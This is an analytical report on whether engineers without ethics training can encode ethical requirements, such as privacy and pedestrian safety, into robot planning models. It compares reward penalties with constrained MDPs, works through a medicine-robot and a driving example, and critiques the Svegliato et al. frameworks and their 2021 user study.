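# Can engineers without ethical training write ethical requirements into robot planning models?

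## How a robot's task is modelled and where an ethical requirement can enter

For a robot that carries medicine through a hospital or walks a nursing-home resident to therapy, engineers usually write a formal model of the task rather than script every movement. The model specifies which situations can arise, what the robot can do in each, what is likely to happen next, and what counts as success. A program called a planner then computes from the model what the robot should do. An ethical requirement, such as respecting people while finishing the errand, has to be written into the model or into the software around it. Most of the roboticists, planning researchers and programmers who write these models have no training in moral philosophy or applied ethics, and it is far from obvious that they can write ethical requirements well.

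### A care task as a Markov decision process

Much of the research on ethical planning uses a model called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and a reward function, which scores each step by how good it is for the task. A state contains whatever the planner has to keep track of. For the delivery robot in *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), a state is a square on a nine-by-nine grid plus one bit for whether the robot is carrying an item, and the robot collects a reward when it reaches a destination.

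In an invented example, a robot stands outside a patient's closed door with a cup of medicine. Three states are enough to model the task: outside without an invitation, outside with an invitation, and medicine delivered. The robot has two actions, knock and enter. Knocking brings an invitation with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing. Entering always works, and the robot hands over the medicine as it enters. Every action subtracts 1 point for the time it takes, and delivery adds 10.

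A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, possibly at random with set probabilities. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and the value V of each state under that best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here T is the transition probability, R is the reward, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and γ discounts later rewards. This task is short enough to need no discount, so γ = 1. Walking straight in is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points. Knocking until somebody answers takes two knocks on average, so it is worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 points. The best policy is therefore to walk straight in, which is the correct solution to a model that includes time and the delivery but not privacy.

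Working models are larger but of the same kind. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) models a robot whose mission is to patrol a simulated five-room home and check on a frail person. The home is divided into 30 locations, and every path between neighbouring locations has a risk level. This level represents the probabilities that the robot gets across, that it fails and stays put for the moment, and that it breaks down and the mission ends. The user's predicted movements raise the risk. In one case, the robot's chance of completing its preferred path fell from 97% to 40% because the user was about to cross it, and a detour brought the figure back to about 96%. The model includes distances, risks and predicted movements, but no variable for whether the frail person wants to be checked on at that moment.

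### The same task in PDDL and in temporal logic

The Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, leaves out probabilities in its basic form. It describes an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and its effects, the facts that change afterwards. The step through the patient's door might look like this:

```
(:action enter-room
  :parameters (?r - robot ?d - room)
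  :precondition (at-door ?r ?d)
  :effect (and (inside ?r ?d)
               (not (at-door ?r ?d))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, which the planner fills in with actual robots and rooms. Under the standard definition, which *UniDomain* (2025) follows, the planner must find a sequence of these filled-in actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal.

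Temporal logic describes whole sequences of events. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds somebody blocking its way. The goal is F destination, meaning that the robot eventually arrives. The value of never doing anything dangerous is written G ¬dangerous, where ¬ means "not". For the medicine robot, a privacy condition could be G (inside → invited), meaning that whenever the robot is inside the room, it has an invitation.

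Another candidate, ¬inside U invited, reads as "not inside until invited" but is stricter, because the standard "until" also requires that the invitation come at some point. If the patient never answers, the formula is false, even though the robot has correctly waited in the corridor all day.

### Where the requirement can go

An ethical requirement can enter in several places if the model has a term for it. A formula can't mention an invitation, for example, unless "invited" is among the facts the model tracks. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, encountered this problem with a home-care robot that calls emergency support when it finds its user on the floor. To respect the user's wishes, the robot needed an extra capability to check whether the user assents to the call.

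The simplest place to add an ethical requirement is the reward. An engineer can subtract a penalty whenever the medicine robot enters uninvited. Knocking becomes the better policy once the penalty exceeds the average number of knocks needed to get an answer, which is two for this patient. A penalty of 1 therefore doesn't change the robot's behaviour, while a penalty of 3 makes it knock and wait. But with a patient who is hard of hearing and answers one knock in ten, the robot would still enter uninvited, because the penalty would have to exceed 10 to prevent it.

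Engineers can instead keep the requirement separate from the reward, as a condition that every acceptable policy must meet. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, call such a condition a moral constraint. The planner maximises reward only among the policies that satisfy it, so the robot cannot enter uninvited, no matter how much time that would save. In the PDDL version, adding (invited ?r ?d) to the precondition has the same effect. Absolute conditions are awkward, though, when actions have uncertain outcomes. The office robot in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) reaches the area it is heading for with probability 0.9 and lands in an adjacent one with probability 0.1. Its task description forbids one room outright, but from a certain corridor the robot always has some chance of ending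 up there, so it can only try to complete the feasible part of the task.

Grandi and colleagues rank their conditions. Their blood-delivery robot can ask the person in its way to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which annoys people. "Never dangerous" has the highest rank, "never annoying" comes next and the delivery goals come last, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery to a surgery, an engineer can move the goals up one rank by changing a single integer. The robot then uses the horn, except near the operating theatre, where the horn counts as dangerous.

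A requirement can also be outside the planner, as a rule that overrides a task action. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for a robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. A separate program compares the situation with SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules of the form "if X, do Y, unless Z") and sends the robot tasks that replace the planned ones. If the patient cares about privacy, the robot closes the door before a training session. If the room is too warm, it asks permission to keep the door open. It does not share training or medical data without the patient's consent or with an unauthorised person.

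An older design, the ethical governor, decides while the robot is operating whether an action is required, permitted or prohibited. Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor considers only the immediate step. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses a case from the ethics literature that shows how much this can matter. A diabetic who has lost his insulin has a 40% chance of surviving one hour without it, but only a 16% chance of surviving the two hours until his next supply.

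Finally, if a planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, the model can give ethically doubtful actions a high cost. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype that does this. The user gives each ethical feature of a rule, such as dishonesty, a weight from 1 to 5, and the software converts the rules into action costs in PDDL. It then shows the resulting plan next to the one the planner would have produced without the rules. Like a penalty in the reward, a cost discourages an action without forbidding it, so the planner will still choose the action whenever the alternatives have a higher total cost.

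### Choosing, interpreting, encoding and checking

Suppose a nursing home tells its engineers only that the robot must respect the patient's privacy. Turning that instruction into a working model takes four different jobs, which people often treat as one.

Choosing means deciding which ethical requirements the robot should meet. The nursing home has done part of this by naming privacy, but it has not decided what should happen when privacy conflicts with something else. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that could detect falls in the bathroom by camera. Caregivers thought the monitoring was necessary for their duties, while medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and about respecting a request to stop filming immediately.

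Interpreting turns a principle in ordinary words into exact conditions, thresholds and exceptions. Zhong and Schmiedel held interviews and focus groups with 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would take nursing-home residents to therapy. They found that "privacy" covered three things. Informational privacy concerned what the robot might disclose; one caregiver wanted no talk of family or health in the hallway. Physical privacy concerned access to the resident's room, and social privacy concerned the resident's control over whom to deal with and how often. One resident wanted the robot to knock, come in and explain why it was there, while another said that it should not enter without permission. An engineer who writes "invited" into the precondition for entering has adopted the second resident's view, perhaps without noticing the choice.

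Setting a threshold involves the same sort of decision. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) translates 146 plain-language requirements for a robot that helps people dress into the structured English that FRET, a NASA tool, converts to temporal logic. Corrective action "in a timely manner" became action within 30 seconds. Detecting potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became detection with a probability of at least 0.9, which a robot can satisfy while missing one potential collision in ten. The figures were based on one expert's experience of laboratory dressing experiments, and clarifying the requirements took about ten hours of discussion with that expert over ten weeks. Most of these requirements concerned safety and teamwork, where even a vague word refers to something measurable. It is less clear what an engineer should measure for "privacy",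 so that requirement is probably harder to make precise.

Encoding is writing the exact requirement into the formal model. A person can lose part of a requirement at this step even if everybody had understood it. One of the dressing requirements was that the robot listen for the user's speech while it gives audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both were encoded as the same formula, which covers stopping once the robot detects speech but omits the duty to listen. The code that De Sanctis and colleagues print contains a smaller slip. Their choice to start "too warm" at 26 °C is a matter of interpretation. The comment beside the line reads "Above 26 Celsius", but the condition includes 26 itself, and this mismatch is a matter of encoding.

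Checking a model means finding out whether it permits only what people intended, and software can do some of this. FRET's analysis revealed a conflict between one requirement and two others. The first required the robot to confirm a command immediately in cases of ambiguity or risk, but the other two required it, in certain conditions, to use several input channels first. No such analysis can establish that 30 seconds is the right limit, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a syntactically valid requirement is not necessarily correct.

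Skill at one of these jobs does not guarantee skill at another. De Sanctis and colleagues ran their encoded rules on 750 randomly generated situations, and the robot's obligation matched the expected one every time. But the expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the result is strong evidence that the rules were encoded correctly, not that they were good rules. Earlier, at the suggestion of four reviewers, the team had replaced a clause about physical discomfort with the one about the warm room and the closed door, and added a rule for patients who complain of being tired. A faithful encoding of the first draft would have passed the same kind of test. Conversely, a nurse might know exactly when the robot may enter but write the "until" formula that is false if the patient stays silent.

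### Who does these jobs

Calinescu and colleagues recommend that ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users work out the rules together. Projects often involve a narrower group. In the rehabilitation project, software researchers wrote the rules, and the four reviewers also worked in computing, with no patients or nurses among them. The dressing project divided the work more carefully. Two researchers encoded the requirements, an expert on robot-assisted dressing settled what they meant, and both that expert and a FRET specialist checked every formula. In Principles2Plan, one user does nearly everything, including supplying the principles, editing the rules and reviewing the PDDL code. Zhong and colleagues concede that their intended users are unlikely to know PDDL.

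Researchers who develop the formal methods tend to leave the ethical choices to others. Kolker and colleagues assign the choice of moral theories to stakeholders such as owners, regulators and the people affected. Svegliato and colleagues leave developers to select the moral requirements and the ethical theory, and urge them to seek continual feedback from stakeholders.

In this report, a non-ethicist engineer is someone with technical skill but no training in moral philosophy or applied ethics. The seven planning and robotics experts in the 2021 user study by Svegliato and colleagues nearly fit this definition because they had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. The reviewers in the rehabilitation project are harder to classify because they are computer scientists who publish on ethical rules for machines.

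Few studies directly test whether engineers without ethical training can specify ethical requirements. The 2021 experiment does, but its participants received the exact wording of the requirements, so it provides evidence about whether engineers can encode requirements and little about whether they can choose or interpret them. Most of the other evidence comes from related tasks, such as designing reward functions, reading formal logic and turning legal rules into code, and only partly applies to robots.

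## Encoding a requirement in the reward or as a separate constraint

When engineers want a planner to behave differently, they usually change its reward. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, describe this as the easiest and most popular method, but also the least effective. Engineers control the resulting policy only indirectly, because they have no theory for choosing the numbers that will produce a given behaviour. In research on robots that learn to move by trial and error, most work with fixed penalties likewise relies on weights that engineers tune before training, by hand or by automated search, according to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025).

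Svegliato and colleagues also object that a reward covering both the task and the ethics has to put them on one scale, for example by equating a number of seconds of driving time with a given danger to pedestrians, and there may be no sensible way to do this. Their 2021 method keeps the task and the ethical requirements separate.

### The parts of the method

A developer first writes a decision-making model, such as an MDP, which describes the task and contains no ethics. The developer then writes an ethical context, which holds the details that the ethics depend on, such as a list of forbidden states. The last part is a moral principle, written ρ. It is a function that takes a policy and returns "moral" or "immoral", given the ethical context. The planner solves

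maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

where V^π is the value of policy π for the task.

*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020), a two-page forerunner of this work, has an engineer select the decision-making model and an ethicist select the ethical context. The 2021 paper assigns both choices to "a developer" without giving a reason. The mathematics is the same either way, but the 2021 arrangement needs a developer who can do the ethicist's part.

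To find the best permissible policy, the planner works with occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the number of times the robot can expect to take action a in state s, with later occasions discounted by γ. Every policy has its own set of these numbers, and the planner can search for the best set directly:

maximise Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ over a′ of μ(s′, a′) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) · μ(s, a), for every state s′

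and μ(s, a) ≥ 0

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The middle line ensures that the robot acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. This is a linear program, meaning that it only multiplies the unknown numbers by constants and adds the results. Standard algorithms solve such programs exactly.

The medicine robot from the previous section shows how the numbers work. If it knocks until the patient answers, then μ(uninvited, knock) = 2 and μ(invited, enter) = 1, and the total is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 9 = 7 points. If it walks straight in, μ(uninvited, enter) = 1 and the total is 9. To impose the privacy requirement, an engineer adds one line to the program:

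μ(uninvited, enter) = 0

A separate constraint has no penalty to tune. The robot knocks even for a patient who answers one knock in ten, although the expected total reward drops to −1.

Once the program has a solution, the probability that the robot takes action a in state s is μ(s, a) divided by the sum of the occupancy measures for all actions in s. If several actions in a state have positive occupancy measures, the robot chooses among them at random, using these probabilities.

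### What the requirement costs, and when nothing satisfies it

Svegliato and colleagues call the loss in task value the price of morality:

ψ = ‖V^π*ρ − V^π*‖∞

ψ is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best moral policy (the first term) and the value of the best policy without any ethics (the second). For the medicine robot, the difference is 2 points when it has no invitation and 0 when it has one, so ψ is 2. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein considered using the mean or the median instead, but kept the maximum because an average could hide large losses in a few states. In the 2020 paper, a library robot with duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people takes a longer path, and ψ is 12.7, or 15.2%.

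A nursing home could use such a figure when deciding whether a requirement is worth having. However, the figure measures only the loss in task performance, which can be small even for a badly chosen requirement, and it leaves out any benefit to the patient.

Sometimes no policy satisfies the moral principle, and the system is then "unrealizable". Suppose the nursing home wants no uninvited entry and at most one knock on average, to spare the patient the noise. The first patient needs two knocks on average, so the program has no solution. Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications, and then perhaps to add detail to the model or adjust the ethical context if that is safe. Nashed and colleagues count the failure as a benefit because it makes people ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

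I think they are right that this is a real advantage over penalties.

With a penalty in the reward, the planner always returns some policy, so the engineer gets no warning when the requirement is impossible to meet. If an impossible requirement is written as a separate constraint, the program has no solution, which alerts the engineer to the problem. This only helps if someone acts on it, and an engineer with a deadline can instead raise a tolerance until the program has a solution.

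Even when a solution exists, it may be useless. For example, a robot that is allowed to stand still can satisfy any list of prohibitions by doing so.

### Three frameworks and their formulas

The 2021 paper supplies three ready-made moral principles, each with the name of an ethical theory.

The one for divine command theory uses a set F of forbidden states. A policy is moral if no action it selects has any chance of leading to one of them:

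T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f

In the program, this becomes T(s, a, f) · μ(s, a) = 0. The engineer has little to write. In the example that comes with the researchers' software library, *morality*, the whole ethical context is [0, 4, 10], a list of the forbidden cells in a 15-cell grid.

Even a short list of forbidden states can be hard to write. The three-state model of the medicine robot has no state that an engineer could forbid to protect privacy. Entering with an invitation and entering without one both lead to "medicine delivered", so forbidding that state would forbid the delivery. The engineer would first have to split it into two states, one for entering with an invitation and one for entering without. Nashed and colleagues explain in their 2023 review that each added fact can multiply the number of states, so engineers have a practical reason to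 leave out facts needed only for the ethical requirement.

The framework for prima facie duties, a theory on which several basic duties can conflict, has a set of duties Δ, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty stays within the tolerance:

Σ d(s) · J^π(s) ≤ τ

J^π(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · [Σ φ(δ, s′) + J^π(s′)]

The inner sum runs over the duties neglected in s′. These penalties count only towards the tolerance, not the reward. J is undiscounted, but the linear program uses discounted occupancy measures, so later violations count for less. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps into the task counts as only 0.35 of a violation towards the tolerance. An engineer who takes τ = 1 to mean "one violation" therefore needs a γ close to 1.

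For virtue ethics, the ethical context is a set M of moral trajectories, which are records of the states a moral exemplar passed through and the actions the exemplar took. A policy is moral if each of its choices matches one of these records:

α(s, π(s)) is true for every state s

where α(s, a) is true if some trajectory in M contains action a in state s. The corresponding line in the program is μ(s, a) ≤ [α(s, a)], and the bracket equals 1 if α is true and 0 if it is false. This blocks every action that no exemplar took, as intended. But it also caps the permitted actions at one expected use each, and that isn't in the definition. Suppose the exemplar is a nurse who knocks until the patient answers. A robot that copies her has μ(uninvited, knock) = 2, which is over the cap, so the program would report that no moral policy exists. The slip probably did no harm in the driving simulations,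 where a car has little reason to take the same road twice. It is easily mended by requiring μ(s, a) = 0 wherever α is false and nothing elsewhere, which is the form that two of the constraints in the later paper on moral communities take. Even so, specialists in planning wrote this line, in a paper about reducing developers' errors.

### Three roads and one permitted violation

An invented example shows what a constraint can do that a penalty cannot. A car drives along three roads in turn. On each, it finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy traffic with probability 0.2. Each violation, meaning driving faster than the ethical requirement allows, saves 10 seconds in light traffic and 20 in heavy traffic. The requirement permits one violation per trip on average, similar to the allowance in the 2021 experiment with planning and robotics experts.

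Suppose the engineer subtracts the same penalty, measured in seconds, for every violation. If the penalty is below 10 seconds, every violation is worth it, and the car commits three per trip. If it is between 10 and 20 seconds, only violations in heavy traffic are worth it, and the expected number per trip is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Above 20 seconds, the car commits none. Unless the penalty exactly equals the time a violation saves, which leaves the car indifferent, no uniform penalty gives an expected number of exactly one.

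With the constraint, the planner uses the allowance where each violation saves the most time. The car always commits a violation in heavy traffic, which uses up 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is used in light traffic, which the car meets 2.4 times per trip on average, so it commits a violation there one time in six. It saves 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 seconds per trip on average.

The engineer could also set a different penalty on each road. With a penalty below 10 on one road and above 20 on the other two, the car always commits a violation on that road and never on the others. The expected number of violations is exactly one, but the car saves only 12 seconds.

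| How the engineer encodes the requirement | Expected violations | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty below 10 | 3 | 36 |
| Uniform penalty between 10 and 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Uniform penalty above 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Low penalty on one road, high on two | 1 | 12 |
| Constraint of one expected violation | 1 | 16 |

At a penalty of exactly 10, the best constrained policy is among the highest-scoring ones. But a violation in light traffic then doesn't change the score, so policies with anywhere from 0.6 to 3 violations score the same, and maximizing the score need not produce the one with 1. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that the right penalty will always recover the constrained solution "the scalarization fallacy". An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that never chooses actions at random, but a constrained MDP may not.

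*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with an example that has two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward and loses 1 on a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and staying on the right earns 1 on both. If the system starts on the left with probability 0.8 and only the first step counts, the best policy is to stay on the left with probability 0.75. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state does worse.

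Examples like these bear on the dispute over the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true, without accepting or rejecting it outright. At the least, a fixed penalty per violation doesn't capture the goal of capping expected violations.

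How much this matters depends on the requirement. If the car may never commit a violation, any penalty above 20 gives the same behaviour as the constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues note the same exception for limits near the highest or lowest possible value. Even if one violation is allowed, the constraint gains only four seconds over the best penalty. Its greater benefit is probably that the engineer can write down the number given in the requirement. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, explains that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than the desired level. The coefficient's effect is often nonlinear and hard to predict, and a value that works on one problem rarely works on another. With several requirements, the engineer has to tune all the coefficients together.

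The constrained policy can make a car break a rule because of a random draw, which is hard to defend to a person the car hits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions autonomous driving as a field where randomised decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation. An engineer who rules out random decisions should choose the uniform penalty between 10 and 20, because it saves the same 12 seconds as the road-by-road penalties, with 0.6 violations instead of 1.

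A limit on the expected number of violations also doesn't guarantee that any single trip will stay within it. Under the constrained policy, the chance of a violation is one in three on each road, so about 26% of trips have two or three violations. The 2023 review by Nashed and colleagues lists guarantees for individual cases among the benefits of constraints, but adds that constraints on expected behaviour may not provide them. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a more general kind of constraint, which can apply to the whole distribution of outcomes, not only its average. An engineer could use it to limit the probability of more than one violation. The planner might then have to keep a running total of violations, which would make the model larger.

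Finally, the policy commits its violations where there are the most pedestrians, because the requirement counts every violation equally. If a violation in heavy traffic counts as three and one in light traffic still counts as one, the car never commits a violation in heavy traffic, commits one in light traffic five times in twelve, and saves 10 seconds. The linear program solves both cases correctly. The engineer decides whether a pedestrian in a crowd deserves the extra protection by setting the penalties φ.

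### What the driving simulations showed

Svegliato and colleagues tested the frameworks on a simulated car that drives through a small city on three tasks. The speed limit is 25 miles per hour on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. Once on a road, the car observes light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then chooses a low speed (10 miles per hour below the limit), a normal speed (at the limit) or a high speed (10 above it).

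Under divine command theory, one setting forbade only high speed, and another also forbade normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. The duties were "smooth operation" and "careful operation". The car received a low penalty for neglecting smooth operation if it drove slowly in light traffic, and a high penalty for neglecting careful operation if it drove at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy traffic. The exemplars for virtue ethics drove at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. In a second setting, the researchers added "proactive" exemplars, who avoided highways and places full of students. Losses in value are given as percentages of the value of the best policy without ethics.

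| Framework | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | High speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Also normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
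| Exemplars | Cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Most of this is what a working program should produce. Forbidding more states leaves fewer policies to choose from, and raising the tolerance leaves more. The car's behaviour also matches the settings. On one task, when given forbidden states, the car took the shortest route, along three roads, and slowed down for pedestrians. With duties and a tolerance of 9, it took the same route but used up its tolerance on the first road, where it sometimes drove at high speed in light traffic. With both kinds of exemplar, it avoided the highway and took a five-road route through town.

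The last row of the table does not fit the definition. An action is permissible if at least one exemplar took it, so adding exemplars can only widen the car's choice, and the price should fall or stay the same. Instead it rose, from 22.35% to 94.43% on Task 2. Svegliato and colleagues report that the price "increases with more moral trajectories" and treat this as appropriate. The figures make sense if the second setting required trajectories to be both cautious and proactive, a smaller set than either kind alone. That would be a natural requirement, but the union sign in their notation means that either kind is enough.

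The other oddity in the table is that the stricter list of forbidden states and the cautious exemplars have identical figures for every task. They are nearly the same instruction, since a car that may not drive fast, or at normal speed among many pedestrians, has little choice but to drive as the cautious exemplars do. Although the first is named after divine command theory and the second after virtue ethics, the car's behaviour evidently depended on the ethical context the researchers filled in, and hardly at all on the theory.

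The simulations are good evidence that the planner can optimise a task within such constraints, but not that the car is ethical, because their only measure of ethics is the list of states, duties or trajectories that the researchers themselves wrote.

### What the frameworks leave out of the theories

According to the summary in the 2021 paper, divine command theory makes the morality of an action depend on whether a divine entity commands or forbids it. The framework has no such entity. The developer writes the list of forbidden states, which in the simulations came from ordinary road safety. To a believer, the divine source of a command is essential to the theory, and without it the list is just a set of prohibitions that a Kantian or a traffic lawyer could equally well have written. The framework also lacks commands, so the developer can encode "Help the injured pedestrian" only indirectly,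 by forbidding every state in which the car has failed to help.

An absolute ban is also stricter than most human prohibitions. The library robot has a small chance of slipping sideways as it moves. If one square were forbidden, the robot could not move past it on a neighbouring square, because it might slip onto the forbidden one. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses a weaker condition, under which a robot respects a moral constraint as long as it remains "sufficiently unlikely" to violate it. This is more workable, but someone has to decide what probability counts as sufficiently unlikely.

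The framework for duties assumes that penalties for neglecting different duties can be added up. W. D. Ross, the philosopher who proposed the theory in 1930, offered no such formula and left conflicts between duties to judgement in each case. One odd consequence of addition is that, if the penalty is 3 for careless driving and 1 for needlessly slow driving, three slow stretches are as bad as one careless one. Svegliato and colleagues had objected to rewards because they blend things that may have no common measure. Their constraint avoids blending the task with the ethics, but adding penalties still blends one duty with another. The 2023 review, which two of the same researchers co-wrote, mentions the long philosophical debate over whether all good and bad outcomes can be put on one scale in a principled way.

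Under virtue ethics, as the paper summarizes it, the test of an action is whether a virtuous person acting in character would perform it in a *similar* situation. The framework requires the *same* state and action. It doesn't include the exemplar's reasons, so the robot has no guidance in a situation that no exemplar has met. The robot can also combine actions from different exemplars that don't belong together. Suppose one nurse phones the patient and then leaves the medicine outside the door, while another walks straight to the door and hands it over. If the model doesn't record phone calls, a robot may walk straight to the door like the second nurse and leave the medicine there like the first, without anyone having told the patient, which neither nurse would have done.

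Svegliato and colleagues anticipate this kind of criticism. They call the frameworks simplified examples, meant to encode a theory "in a tractable way that may not capture all nuances", and encourage others to build richer ones. In their ethics statement, they add that developers using the method still need to think about which theory, framework and settings to use, and should not pick a framework because it is easy to implement. They also want developers to document a system's limits, for example by telling owners in the user manual if a car accounts for pedestrians but not wildlife.

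This is a fair defence of the mathematics. A simplified model can be useful, and it is sensible to offer engineers forbidden states, weighted penalties and recorded examples. The names are harder to defend. An engineer with no training in ethics who lists cells under the heading "divine command theory" could easily believe that the result complies with an ethical theory. The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon has something close to this in mind when he accuses researchers in the field of beginners' mistakes. A heading such as "forbidden states" would serve the same purpose without encouraging that belief.

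### Adding other people to the model

The three frameworks represent nobody except the robot, and treat pedestrians as a feature of the road. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein extend the method to the moral community, meaning everyone whose welfare deserves consideration. Their systems can model other people and vehicles individually, each with its own states and value function. An "inclusive" system models every member of the community, a "selective" one models some of them, and an "exclusive" one models none.

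They use these models to define three more principles, each with a tolerance τ:

- **The Golden Rule:** no action may lower the expected value of any other agent by more than τ.
- **Act utilitarianism:** the robot must choose an action for which the total expected value of all the other agents in the model is within τ of the highest possible.
- **The veil of ignorance:** the robot's own value may differ by at most τ from that of any agent in the same situation, once certain facts, such as who has right of way, are ignored.

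The researchers tested them on cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with right of way can let another in or continue, and every car loses one point for each time step it waits. Without an ethical requirement, the car with right of way always continues. Under act utilitarianism, it always gives way for tolerances below 1.8, gives way in some states for tolerances between 1.8 and 3.8, and always continues above 3.8. Under the Golden Rule, it gives way in some states for tolerances below 0.48 and never gives way above that. The veil of ignorance permits no policy when the tolerance is below a threshold, which ranges from 1.5 to 1.78 depending on which facts are ignored.

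An engineer who sets τ therefore decides how considerate the car will be, in units that few road users would understand. Nashed and colleagues concede that predicting which policy a principle will produce "remains challenging", though they think it is easier than with a modified reward. They also say that these principles place a much heavier burden on engineers, who must model the other agents as well as their own agent, and that deciding who belongs to the moral community takes expertise from outside AI.

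The quality of those models mattered a great deal. In one test, the researchers substituted uniform guesses for the functions that predict how the car's actions affect other cars. The car then continued at every tolerance under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, as it would have without any ethical requirements.

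## The 2021 experiment with planning and robotics experts

Svegliato and colleagues intended their method for any developer, and their 2021 paper includes a small experiment on whether others could use it. Seven planning and robotics experts with experience in MDPs but not in ethics each programmed the simulated car in two ways.

### The two tasks

The researchers gave every expert the requirement and a finished model of driving through the city to the office from any location. The model already recorded the car's speed and the pedestrian traffic, the two facts the requirement depended on. Under this requirement, the car could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once "in expectation", meaning on average over many trips. It could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic.

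Each expert enforced this requirement twice, once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance for the framework of prima facie duties. The order of the two tasks was random. Changing the reward was a reasonable comparison, since most of the articles that *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) reviews modify either the reward or the policy function.

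The paper doesn't print the experts' answers, but a correct ethical context can be very short. With a tolerance of 1, these penalties would do:

| | Low speed | Normal speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heavy traffic | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

Only the last entry is difficult. The framework cannot rule out an action completely, because every penalty is a finite number. If an expert entered 1 there too, the car would choose the forbidden speed whenever it used its allowance in heavy traffic, because that would save more time for the same penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, a single such drive in a thousand trips would use up the whole allowance, and using the allowance in other ways would always save more time. To choose this number, an expert therefore had to understand how the planner trades penalties against time, which takes technical skill but no view about how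 a car ought to treat pedestrians.

### What the experts produced

With the ethical context, every policy met the requirement and committed exactly one violation. With the changed reward, most policies either broke the requirement or took longer than necessary. The aggressive ones were faster than the same expert's ethical-context policy but committed more than one violation, while the conservative ones were slower and committed fewer than one. The experts took an average of 24 minutes for the ethical context and 45 for the reward.

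Svegliato and colleagues averaged the violations over ten simulated trips. A result of exactly one is surprising when the traffic is random, but the speed limits could explain it. On a city street, driving at 35 miles per hour instead of 25 in light traffic saves about 41 seconds per mile, and driving at 25 instead of 15 in heavy traffic saves 96. The savings are about 15 and 23 seconds on a county road, and only 6 and 7 on a highway. If a route has one city street and its roads are about equally long, the planner saves the most time by using the whole allowance on that street. The car then commits a violation there on every trip, whatever the traffic.

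The same figures suggest why the reward was so much harder to get right. Suppose every road is a mile long and an expert penalizes each violation by 30 seconds. This works on a route with one city street, because only the violations on that street save more than 30 seconds. But the same penalty produces two violations per trip from a starting point with two city streets ahead, and none from one with only county roads and highways ahead. If each expert wrote a single reward function for the whole city, as the description suggests, one would expect a mixture of aggressive and conservative policies.

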